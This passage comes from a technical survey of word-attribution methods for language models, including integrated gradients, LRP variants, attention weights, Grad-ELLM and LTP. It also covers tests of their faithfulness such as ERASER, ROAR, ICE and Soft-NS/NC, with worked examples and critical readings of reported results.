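Suppose the word is at (4, 4), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the path has four steps. If the anchor is at (1, 5), its first coordinate stays the same because it lies between 0 and 4. Its second coordinate is outside that range, so 4 − ¼ × 4 = 3 replaces it. The path then passes through (1, 3), two units from the real word at (1, 5). Without this adjustment, the path could double back, but the sum that approximates the integral requires each coordinate to move in only one direction.

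Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT and two related models, each with three collections of film reviews. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the shortest reviews, removing the top-scored 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients. Their figures are more mixed than their claim that the method beat all the others in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. When they kept only the top-scored words of a review, input times gradient preserved BERT's prediction better than their method did on all three collections.

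The figures also cast some doubt on the explanation for the gains. Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for choosing the anchor. For BERT, one rule produced paths much closer to real words, but the other scored better on nearly every test. Closeness to real words may help, but something else matters too, possibly the fact that every word in the sentence moves at once. Because of this, even a path made up entirely of real words would pass through sentences that nobody would write.

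### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and divides it among the last layer's inputs. It then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the words. The shares, called relevance, should add up to the same total at every layer. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to score pixels in image classification, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

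The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If a unit adds up contributions of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 8, its inputs get 6 and 2. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so a relevance of 1 is divided into shares of 500 and −499. Implementations therefore add a small constant, ε, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4, but they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost.

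*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, these shares are exactly the leave-one-out scores, if leaving a word out means replacing it with zero. One pass then scores every word, without a separate run for each. A Transformer isn't linear, mainly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the words.

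### Relevance through one attention step

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each token, which gives each token a match score. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose that an attention head at the closing colon of the review prompt attends only to "gorgeous" and "movie". Their match scores are 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For simplicity, let their values be single numbers, 3 and −2. The head's output is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.0. Suppose that the output's relevance is also 2.0.

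CP-LRP, a method from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. As a result, "gorgeous" gets 2.4 and "movie" gets −0.4.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the weights, since the model computed those from the words as well. In the example, this takes three steps:

1. Each product of a weight and a value splits its relevance equally between the two. The values get 1.2 and −0.2, and the weights get the same amounts.
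2. Each match score gets its own value × (its weight's relevance − its weight × the total relevance of the weights). For "gorgeous" this is 1.39 × (1.2 − 0.8 × 1.0) = 0.55. For "movie" it is 0, because the match score is 0.
3. A match score is itself a product of a query and a key, so the 0.55 splits into about 0.28 for the query at the colon and 0.28 for the key at "gorgeous".

| Position | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Fall in output if deleted |
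|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous" | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| "movie" | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Colon | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.6 | – |

The last column shows what happens when the remaining word receives all the attention. Neither method predicts this result, because both use the attention weights from before the deletion, and deleting a word changes those weights a lot.

AttnLRP's total is too low because 1.0 of relevance went into the softmax and only 0.55 came out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the softmax rule as input times gradient. Like that method, the rule lets hardly any relevance through when one token takes nearly all the attention, because the softmax is then almost flat. The rule also depends on the level of the match scores, which has no effect on the model. Adding 1 to both scores would not change the attention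 weights, but it would change the scores' relevance from 0.55 and 0 to about 0.95 and −0.40.

You et al. prove a related fault in the equal split. Take *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. This violates Sundararajan et al.'s axiom of implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros give 8 to each input, whatever the grouping. The position of a bracket is hardly a difference that anyone wants explained, even if one thinks that an explanation of how a network reached its output should depend on how the network is built.

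In tests on BERT with film reviews, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in early ones. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that inserted or deleted words in order of their scores. Leave-one-out gives redundant words a score of zero, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of quality, and these results don't establish which method is more faithful.

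Software can implement AttnLRP by changing how the backward pass treats products, normalization and activation functions. *AttnLRP* reports that the method needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues ran it on models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. The human effort is greater, because each new kind of network module needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining the rules for elementary operations instead, so that they apply to any module built from those operations.

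### The dispute over attention weights

The model already computes an attention weight between 0 and 1 for each token, so many researchers displayed these weights directly as heat maps. These maps can be misleading. In the example above, "movie" has a positive weight of 0.2 but lowers the output because its value is negative.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if two very different heat maps go with the same output, we can't present either as the reason for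 it.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, although in a real model the weights come from parameters that have to work for all texts. So they trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They then inserted the weights from each model into a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones did, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about which words matter. They also found that on some datasets a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned weights, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

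A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose two positions have the same value, 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights, as in Jain and Wallace's experiment, leaves the output at 2, even though 90% of the output in the actual run came from the first position. The weights show where the head read from, but not whether reading elsewhere would have changed the output. Jain and Wallace refuted the use of attention weights as evidence of what the output depended on, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make the weights meaningless.

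Turning attention weights on positions into word scores is harder in a Transformer, which has many layers and heads. By the later layers, the hidden state at "movie" may mostly hold information from other words, so a high attention weight on that position is weak evidence that the word itself matters. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, as You and colleagues note.

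### Recent methods for decoder-only models

Most current chatbots are decoder-only models, which predict each token from the text before it. Huang and Chan designed a method for them called Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. In one layer, the score of token *i* is

*H*ᵢ = max(0, Σ_c *w*_c × λᵢ × *v*ᵢ_c),

where *c* runs over the dimensions, or channels, of the attention output at the last position. The channel weight *w*_c is the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to channel *c*, *v*ᵢ_c is the entry for that channel in token *i*'s value vector, and λᵢ is the token weight. Grad-ELLM adds up the scores from several layers.

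If λᵢ were the actual attention weight, the sum would be input times gradient for the attention output, with the weights held constant as in CP-LRP. Huang and Chan instead rescale the match scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, because a softmax tends to hide tokens that contain much the same information as the highest-scoring one. For match scores of 6, 5 and 0, the softmax would give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, while the rescaled ones are 1, 0.83 and 0. This may make redundant words visible, but the scores no longer reflect the attention weights that the model used. The max(0, …) also removes every word that counted against the output, so the scores cannot satisfy completeness.

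Huang and Chan tested the scores by blanking words at random, with higher-scored words more likely to be blanked, and measuring how far the model's probabilities shifted. They kept the average number of blanked words the same for every method. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM came first on both main models, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the next best method on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55, below the 0.57 for the raw attention weights of the last layer. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report, and ran integrated gradients with only 16 points, fewer than its inventors recommend. Both choices favour Grad-ELLM, so the evidence that it improves on simpler methods is weak.

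*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the chosen token's column of the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, and carries this vector back through the network. At each block, LTP calculates which vector at the block's input would give roughly the same contribution to the logit, and adds it to the current vector, just as the block adds its output to the hidden state. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches its position at the bottom of the network.

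Like AttnLRP, LTP has to divide credit at every product. It gives half to content, meaning the value vectors and their counterpart in the feed-forward block, and half to control, meaning the queries, keys and gates that determine how much content passes. Jantsch and colleagues varied this division and found that scores for words did best with 50% to 70% on content, and scores for heads and neurons with about 20%. They chose 50% for both. Nothing in the model determines how much credit belongs to a word and how much to the mechanism that selected it, so any such figure is a convention that happens to work well on tests.

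To test the word scores, they replaced the embeddings of the top-scored tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. They then kept only the top-scored tokens and recorded it again. The table gives the second probability minus the first, aggregated over different numbers of tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
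|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient did little better than random scores on the factual statements and worse on the other two tasks, which is expected if sensitivity is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. Raw attention weights did about as well as integrated gradients, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention weights contain useful information. LTP's lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ranking of methods on five other models. But this comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method closest to LTP and the source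 of its softmax approximation, so it can't show how much LTP adds to AttnLRP.

Zeroed embeddings are unfamiliar inputs, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites part of the network during a run and measures the change in output. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 across 1,024 attention heads, most of which had almost no effect on the output. The rankings agreed closely for the heads with a noticeable effect (a rank correlation of 0.905) but only loosely for all heads together (0.39). This is good evidence that LTP finds the important heads, but only indirect evidence for its word scores.

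LTP's scores don't add up to the logit, because the softmax approximation loses some of the total in every layer. On a normalized measure of the gap, where 0 means no gap, LTP had 0.73 and input times gradient had 1.01. Individual scores are therefore safer to read as a ranking than as shares of the output. LTP also explains a logit rather than a probability, so it misses parts of the network that help the chosen token only by lowering the logits of other tokens.

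### Cost, access and what the scores support

Huang and Chan timed several of these methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table includes value zeroing for comparison because that method measures an effect by intervening in the network.

| Method | Seconds per review | Access needed | Claim that the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | Attention weights | Presence: information at this position could reach the output |
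| Plain gradient | 0.63 | Gradients | Sensitivity to very small changes |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | Gradients | Effect of absence, if the model were linear |
| Integrated gradients, 16 points | 6.45 | Gradients | Effect of replacing the whole text with the baseline, divided among its words |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | Gradients, queries, keys and values | Roughly, a word's positive effect through attention |
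| AttnLRP and LTP | Not timed; about one backward pass | Gradients or activations, and rules for the architecture | Effect of absence, approximately, for the computation as it ran |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | Control of the network's internals | Effect of absence, as measured |

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems don't provide. Speed matters more as texts get longer. For the questions about a passage, LTP took 129 seconds, while activation patching took almost an hour and a half.

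A practical compromise is to score all the words with a fast method and then remove only the top ten or so, both one at a time and all together. This measures the effect of those words instead of approximating it, and takes about a dozen extra runs. It can't recover a word that the fast method missed, and if that method is the plain gradient, saturation may hide the words that matter most.

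## How is it tested whether the scores reflect what the model uses?

Nobody has a list of the words an ordinary model used, so researchers test the scores indirectly. In most tests, they remove the top-scored words, or keep only those, and measure how the output changes over hundreds or thousands of texts. In a few tests, they alter the model or its training data so that they know something about the right answer in advance.

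### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, defined two measures that became standard. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the top-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

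If *r* contains everything the model relied on, removing it should lower the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If *r* is enough for the prediction, keeping only *r* should hardly lower the probability, so a low sufficiency score is good, even though the name suggests the opposite.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.88 probability of being positive if it contains either "superb" or "wonderful", and 0.50 if it contains neither. An attribution that selects only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because "superb" alone preserves the prediction. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because "wonderful" preserves the prediction when "superb" is removed. Selecting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.38.

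Both measures require a decision about how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. For the second version, they averaged the results:

[1/(|*B*| + 1)] × Σ [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*ₖ)],

where |*B*| = 5 is the number of cut-offs, *r*ₖ is the selection at cut-off *k*, and *k* runs from 0, where nothing is removed, to 5.

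A deletion curve extends this to the whole text. The tester removes words from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability after each step. A good attribution makes the curve fall early, which leaves a small area under it. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the top-scored words first, so it should rise early. Some versions remove larger units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, and reports that its method did better in all 40 comparisons. These are much weaker evidence than 40 independent tests would be, because they combine five underlying attribution methods, two models, two datasets and two related measures, all with the same replacement token.

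These curves depend only on how the scores rank the words. Scores of 9, 2 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 3, 2 and 1, so a good curve doesn't show that the first word matters 4.5 times as much as the second. Checking that the scores add up to the target minus its baseline tests their size, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed for completeness pass this check trivially.

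DeYoung and colleagues compared three sets of scores with random ones. The table shows their results for film reviews, averaged over the five cut-offs. The classifier combined BERT with a recurrent network.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
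| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention agreed best with the annotators but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, so again the most plausible scores were not the most faithful. LIME did best on both faithfulness measures, but it had an advantage because it fits its scores to the effects of removing words, and the test also removes words. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

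The last row also shows a problem, because removing random words lowered the probability by 0.058, nearly half as much as removing the words that attention ranked highest. Some of that drop may come from random selections that happened to include important words. The rest may occur whichever words are removed.

### Damaged inputs and retraining

Text with words removed differs from the text the model was trained on, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the removed words mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in images. Their classifier identified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached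 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
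3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for several percentages, with five new models each time. The attribution that makes accuracy fall fastest is the best.

Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy without retraining fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

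On three large image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores under ROAR, and mostly did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Two methods that average many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random scores.

ROAR measures how well a new model can predict the label from what is left, not what the original model used, so these results are less damaging to gradient methods than they appear. For the earlier example of a classifier that uses only the rating in a film review, a faithful attribution puts the rating first. But once the rating is removed, a retrained classifier can learn to use "dreadful" and "tedious", so accuracy may hardly fall and ROAR would rank the faithful attribution as poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features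 can delay the fall in accuracy, and they recommend testing several percentages to detect this. That helps when a method ranks all the redundant features highly, but there is no basis for a faithful method to do so when the model ignores some of them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove the stronger point that an attribution containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than a faithful one. Their example amounts to two coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. Some models rely on the first coin and others on the second, and a faithful attribution gives the top score to whichever coin the model relies on. When a model relies on the second coin, ROAR removes that coin and the label can still be recovered from the first, which worsens the faithful attribution's result. An attribution that gives the first coin the top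 score for every model gets a perfect result.

They then looked for the same effect in real images. They blurred attribution maps, either by averaging neighbouring scores or by taking the highest score nearby. Blurring didn't use the model, so it couldn't add information about it. Yet averaging improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the maximum improved it in 74, probably because blurring the maps leads to whole patches being removed. In one collection of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random 50% of pixels were removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

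This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. A similar approach for text would spread each word's score to its neighbours so that the test removes whole phrases. Neither group tried this, but a phrase usually carries more of the meaning than the same number of scattered words. A good ROAR result therefore shows that the removed parts were useful for predicting the label, and methods can be compared fairly only if their selections have similar shapes.

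ROAR is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered image collections, which rules out the approach for large language models in practice.

### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

F-Fidelity, which Xu Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes the existing model on randomly masked inputs instead of training new models from scratch. These masks do not depend on any attribution, so the same fine-tuned model can be used to compare all attribution methods. This also avoids a problem in ROAR, where the attribution determines the pattern of gaps, and that pattern can itself reveal the label. During the test, F-Fidelity removes only a limited random part of the selected features at a time, to keep the inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning.

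The test still uses an altered model. Basu and Chakraborty object that it shows whether an attribution would be faithful if the model understood damaged inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model in use. Fine-tuning might change which words the model relies on, and a good result for the new model would then be weak evidence about the original. The test also takes hours for each dataset and requires access to the weights.

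A model that learns to handle masked words in its original training, like the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has no such gap. That paper defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a particular set of interventions, such as masking words, and a stated tolerance for error. The scores must predict the effects of the interventions within that tolerance, and the model must have seen such altered inputs in training or been explicitly trained to handle them. Under this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary chatbot can't establish faithfulness, however good the result, because the chatbot doesn't meet the training condition. The standard is coherent, but it doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing model.

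*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises two further problems with testing language models this way. Unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. A model may also answer from facts it memorised in training, so masking the relevant words in the prompt doesn't change the answer. An attribution that credits those words is then arguably unfaithful, since the model didn't need them. But the answer could also stay the same because other words in the prompt give the same information, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model relied on memory.

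### Random words of equal size

Basu and Chakraborty's test, ICE, estimates how much of the effect comes from damaging the text, without changing the model. It compares the top-scored words with random selections of the same number of words from the same text. Both selections leave equally short texts, so only a better-than-chance result should count in the attribution's favor.

ICE keeps the selected words and alters the rest. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for its prediction on the original text, *s*(∅) the score for an empty text with the same instruction, and *s*(*r*) the score when only the selected words remain. The share of the prediction that survives, which the researchers call normalized score retention, is

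retention = [*s*(*r*) − *s*(∅)] / [*s*(*x*) − *s*(∅)].

In the film-review example, the score is 0.78 for the complete text, 0.50 for the empty text and 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the words that attention selects. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The other removal operator, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, and the researchers exclude words that would reveal the label. With this operator, the score is 0.61 and retention is 0.39.

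ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random selections. The share of these that the attribution beats is its win rate.

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random selections beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| *p*-value | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The *p*-value here is calculated with Basu and Chakraborty's formula, which adds 1 to the number of random selections that did at least as well and divides the total by 51. For a single text, a win rate of 92% or higher would occur by chance about one time in ten, although Basu and Chakraborty describe 92% as strong evidence of faithfulness. The average over many texts is much more informative.

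They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English tasks were judging sentiment in short sentences from film reviews, judging sentiment in long reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. For each task, they used 500 examples, selected the top 20% of tokens, and compared attention weights with gradients. They also tested sentiment in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic.

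The result often depended on whether words were removed by deletion or infill. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2's attention scores on the sentence-pair task, which had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. Qwen's win rates on the same task were 77.3% and 77.5%. Across the 28 combinations of model and English task, changing the operator moved attention across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence in five cases (18%). Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but infill gave higher win rates for most models on long reviews, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little coherent text.

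In a smaller test on GPT-2, a third operator, which replaces the removed words with a token for unknown words, produced an even larger gap. Attention's win rate on short reviews was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% with this operator. Basu and Chakraborty discarded it because the outputs were degenerate. This is reasonable, but it means a tester has to judge which operators are valid before interpreting agreement between them.

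When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, meaning that the top-scored words preserved the prediction less well than random ones. Fourteen of these combinations used gradients and four used attention. In several examples from Llama 3.1, the gradient method scored "a" highest and gave the adjectives little or no weight. But half of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, and the confidence intervals reported for other combinations extend two to six points either way, so perhaps nine are clearly worse than random. These include GPT-2's gradients on the sentence-pair task, which had a win rate of 29.5%.

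The results varied even more across languages, from 12.0% to 82.7% for attention. Part of this variation comes from the datasets. For GPT-2 in French, the win rate was 15.8% on reviews written in French and 37.6% on English reviews translated into French. The wording of the prompt also matters. On short English reviews, GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 72.7% with the standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. A method's win rate may therefore not hold if the model, prompt, dataset or operator changes.

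These win rates, which measure faithfulness, had almost no correlation with human annotations on the sentence-pair task. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. Since a correlation of 0.14 would explain only 2% of the variation, the finding is strong evidence against using human agreement as a substitute for a faithfulness test on this task. The same may not hold for tasks where people and models are more likely to rely on the same words.

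Basu and Chakraborty claim that no earlier framework tested against random selections of equal size. DeYoung and colleagues did report random scores, averaged over ten runs, but did not test whether the differences were significant. Comparing against random selections makes a large difference. In a related experiment that removed steps of a model's written reasoning instead of words, a result was positive under the older measure if comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and under ICE if the win rate was above 55%. The two disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the older measure was positive, because removing random steps had often done just as much damage.

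Random selections are easy to beat, though, because most words in a review are words like "the" and "movie". Someone could do it by using a dictionary to pick out the adjectives, without ever looking at the model. ICE has no control for this, whereas Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector as one for images. Selections of the same size can also damage the input by different amounts, as the comparison of scattered pixels with a rectangle shows. A high win rate shows that, under the chosen operator, the selected words preserve this output better than most selections of the same size, but not that their order is right or that the attribution found them by tracking the model.

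### Soft removal and the number of words kept

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat a word as either selected or not, although attributions usually give every word a different score. In 2024, Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed softer versions that use scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities and blank a word by setting its embedding to zero.

For Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. For Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, each word disappears with that probability. Both then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance,

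*H* = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√*p* − √*p*′)²],

where *p* and *p*′ are a token's probabilities before and after the change, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. If *H*₀ is the distance after blanking every word, then

Soft-NS = max(0, *H*₀ − *H* after keeping) / *H*₀

Soft-NC = *H* after removing / *H*₀.

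A higher result is better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, but a method can do very well on both without showing which words matter. Suppose it gives every word a score of 0.99. The Soft-NS test then keeps nearly all the words, so the output hardly changes and the result is close to 1. The Soft-NC test removes nearly all the words, so the result is again close to 1.

Huang and Chan found this bias in practice. When they tested Llama on long film reviews, random scores ranked second on Soft-NS, mainly because they kept about 80 words on average, while most real methods kept around 20.

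Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a fixed fraction π. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average. Squaring them (α = 2) gives 0.64 and 0.16, which keep 40%. A method that originally gave 0.64 and 0.16 would then get the same result as one that gave 0.8 and 0.4, as it should if both express the same ranking on different scales. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

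The table's first two columns come from the original test on film reviews, and the last two are averages over five datasets and two models, Llama and Mistral.

| Scores | Words kept | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
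| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The correction moves random scores from second place to last on Soft-NS, which is good evidence that it removes a real bias. It also removes most of the differences between the other methods, so the earlier ranking largely reflected how many words each method kept.

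Corrected Soft-NC is harder to trust. Grad-ELLM ranks first, but random scores do as well as attention and value zeroing. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, every method scored between 1.5 and 2.4 for one of the two models. A value above 1 means that blanking some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. Blanking everything removes the most information, so lost information can't easily explain this, and part of the effect is probably a reaction to damaged input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that partly blanked inputs may still be unlike any natural text. They also report that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the model needs more context than a smaller selection provides or the methods rank the top words incorrectly.

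They also ran deletion and insertion tests, which depend only on the order in which a method ranks the tokens. They removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted label changed. On deletion, attention came first with Mistral and value zeroing came first with Llama, although these two methods did no better than random scores on corrected Soft-NC. On insertion, gradient-based methods led for both models. Unequal numbers of words can't explain these differences, because all the tests control for that. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar instability in image classification, where the ranking of six attribution methods on deletion and insertion curves changed with the value that replaced the missing pixels. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test and the removal operator.

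### Planted shortcuts

To avoid damaging the text by removing words, researchers can test attributions on models for which the important words are known. Bastings and colleagues trained such models to rely on invented tokens. Some of the labelling rules depended on one token and others on two, for example on which came first. The researchers then measured whether attribution methods ranked the invented tokens at the top.

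They compared gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several versions. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even when a single token determined the label. Scoring tokens by the length of the plain gradient, which many researchers had considered too simple, worked remarkably well for BERT.

This appears to conflict with Jantsch and colleagues' results for Llama, where plain gradients were hardly better than random scores. The models and tasks differ, and the tests also measure different things. Saturation at the output shrinks the gradients of all the words in a text by the same factor, so a dominant planted token can still get the highest score. When the evidence is spread over many ordinary words, as in most reviews, a method must rank all of them well to pass a test that removes the top-scored words. A method that is good at exposing a single crude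 shortcut can therefore be bad at explaining ordinary predictions.

Planted tokens are also conspicuous, so a method that favoured rare tokens would find them. A careful tester should therefore also run the method on a model that never learned the rule and check that the same tokens no longer rank highly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted signals in images and found that attribution methods sometimes indicated reliance on a signal that the model did not use. The methods were also ineffective when the person looking at the explanation didn't know which signal to expect, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Bastings and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty because a program that knows the planted tokens checks their ranks. A good result therefore shows that a method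 can find a cue of that kind in that type of model, but not that a developer would recognise an unfamiliar shortcut from the heat map.

### Randomised weights

An attribution that reflects what a trained model has learned should change if someone destroys what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the attributions before and after. They also trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training data, and compared its attributions with those of a normally trained model.

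Plain gradients passed the tests, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when most of the upper layers were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which looks convincing to people because edges outline the objects in a photograph. A method with this fault can't show what a model has learned.

A similar fault could affect text. With input times gradient, words with long embedding vectors tend to get large scores even if the gradients are random. If the test randomises the later layers but leaves the embedding table intact, the same words may stand out before and after, and the heat map will partly show the lengths of the vectors in the table.

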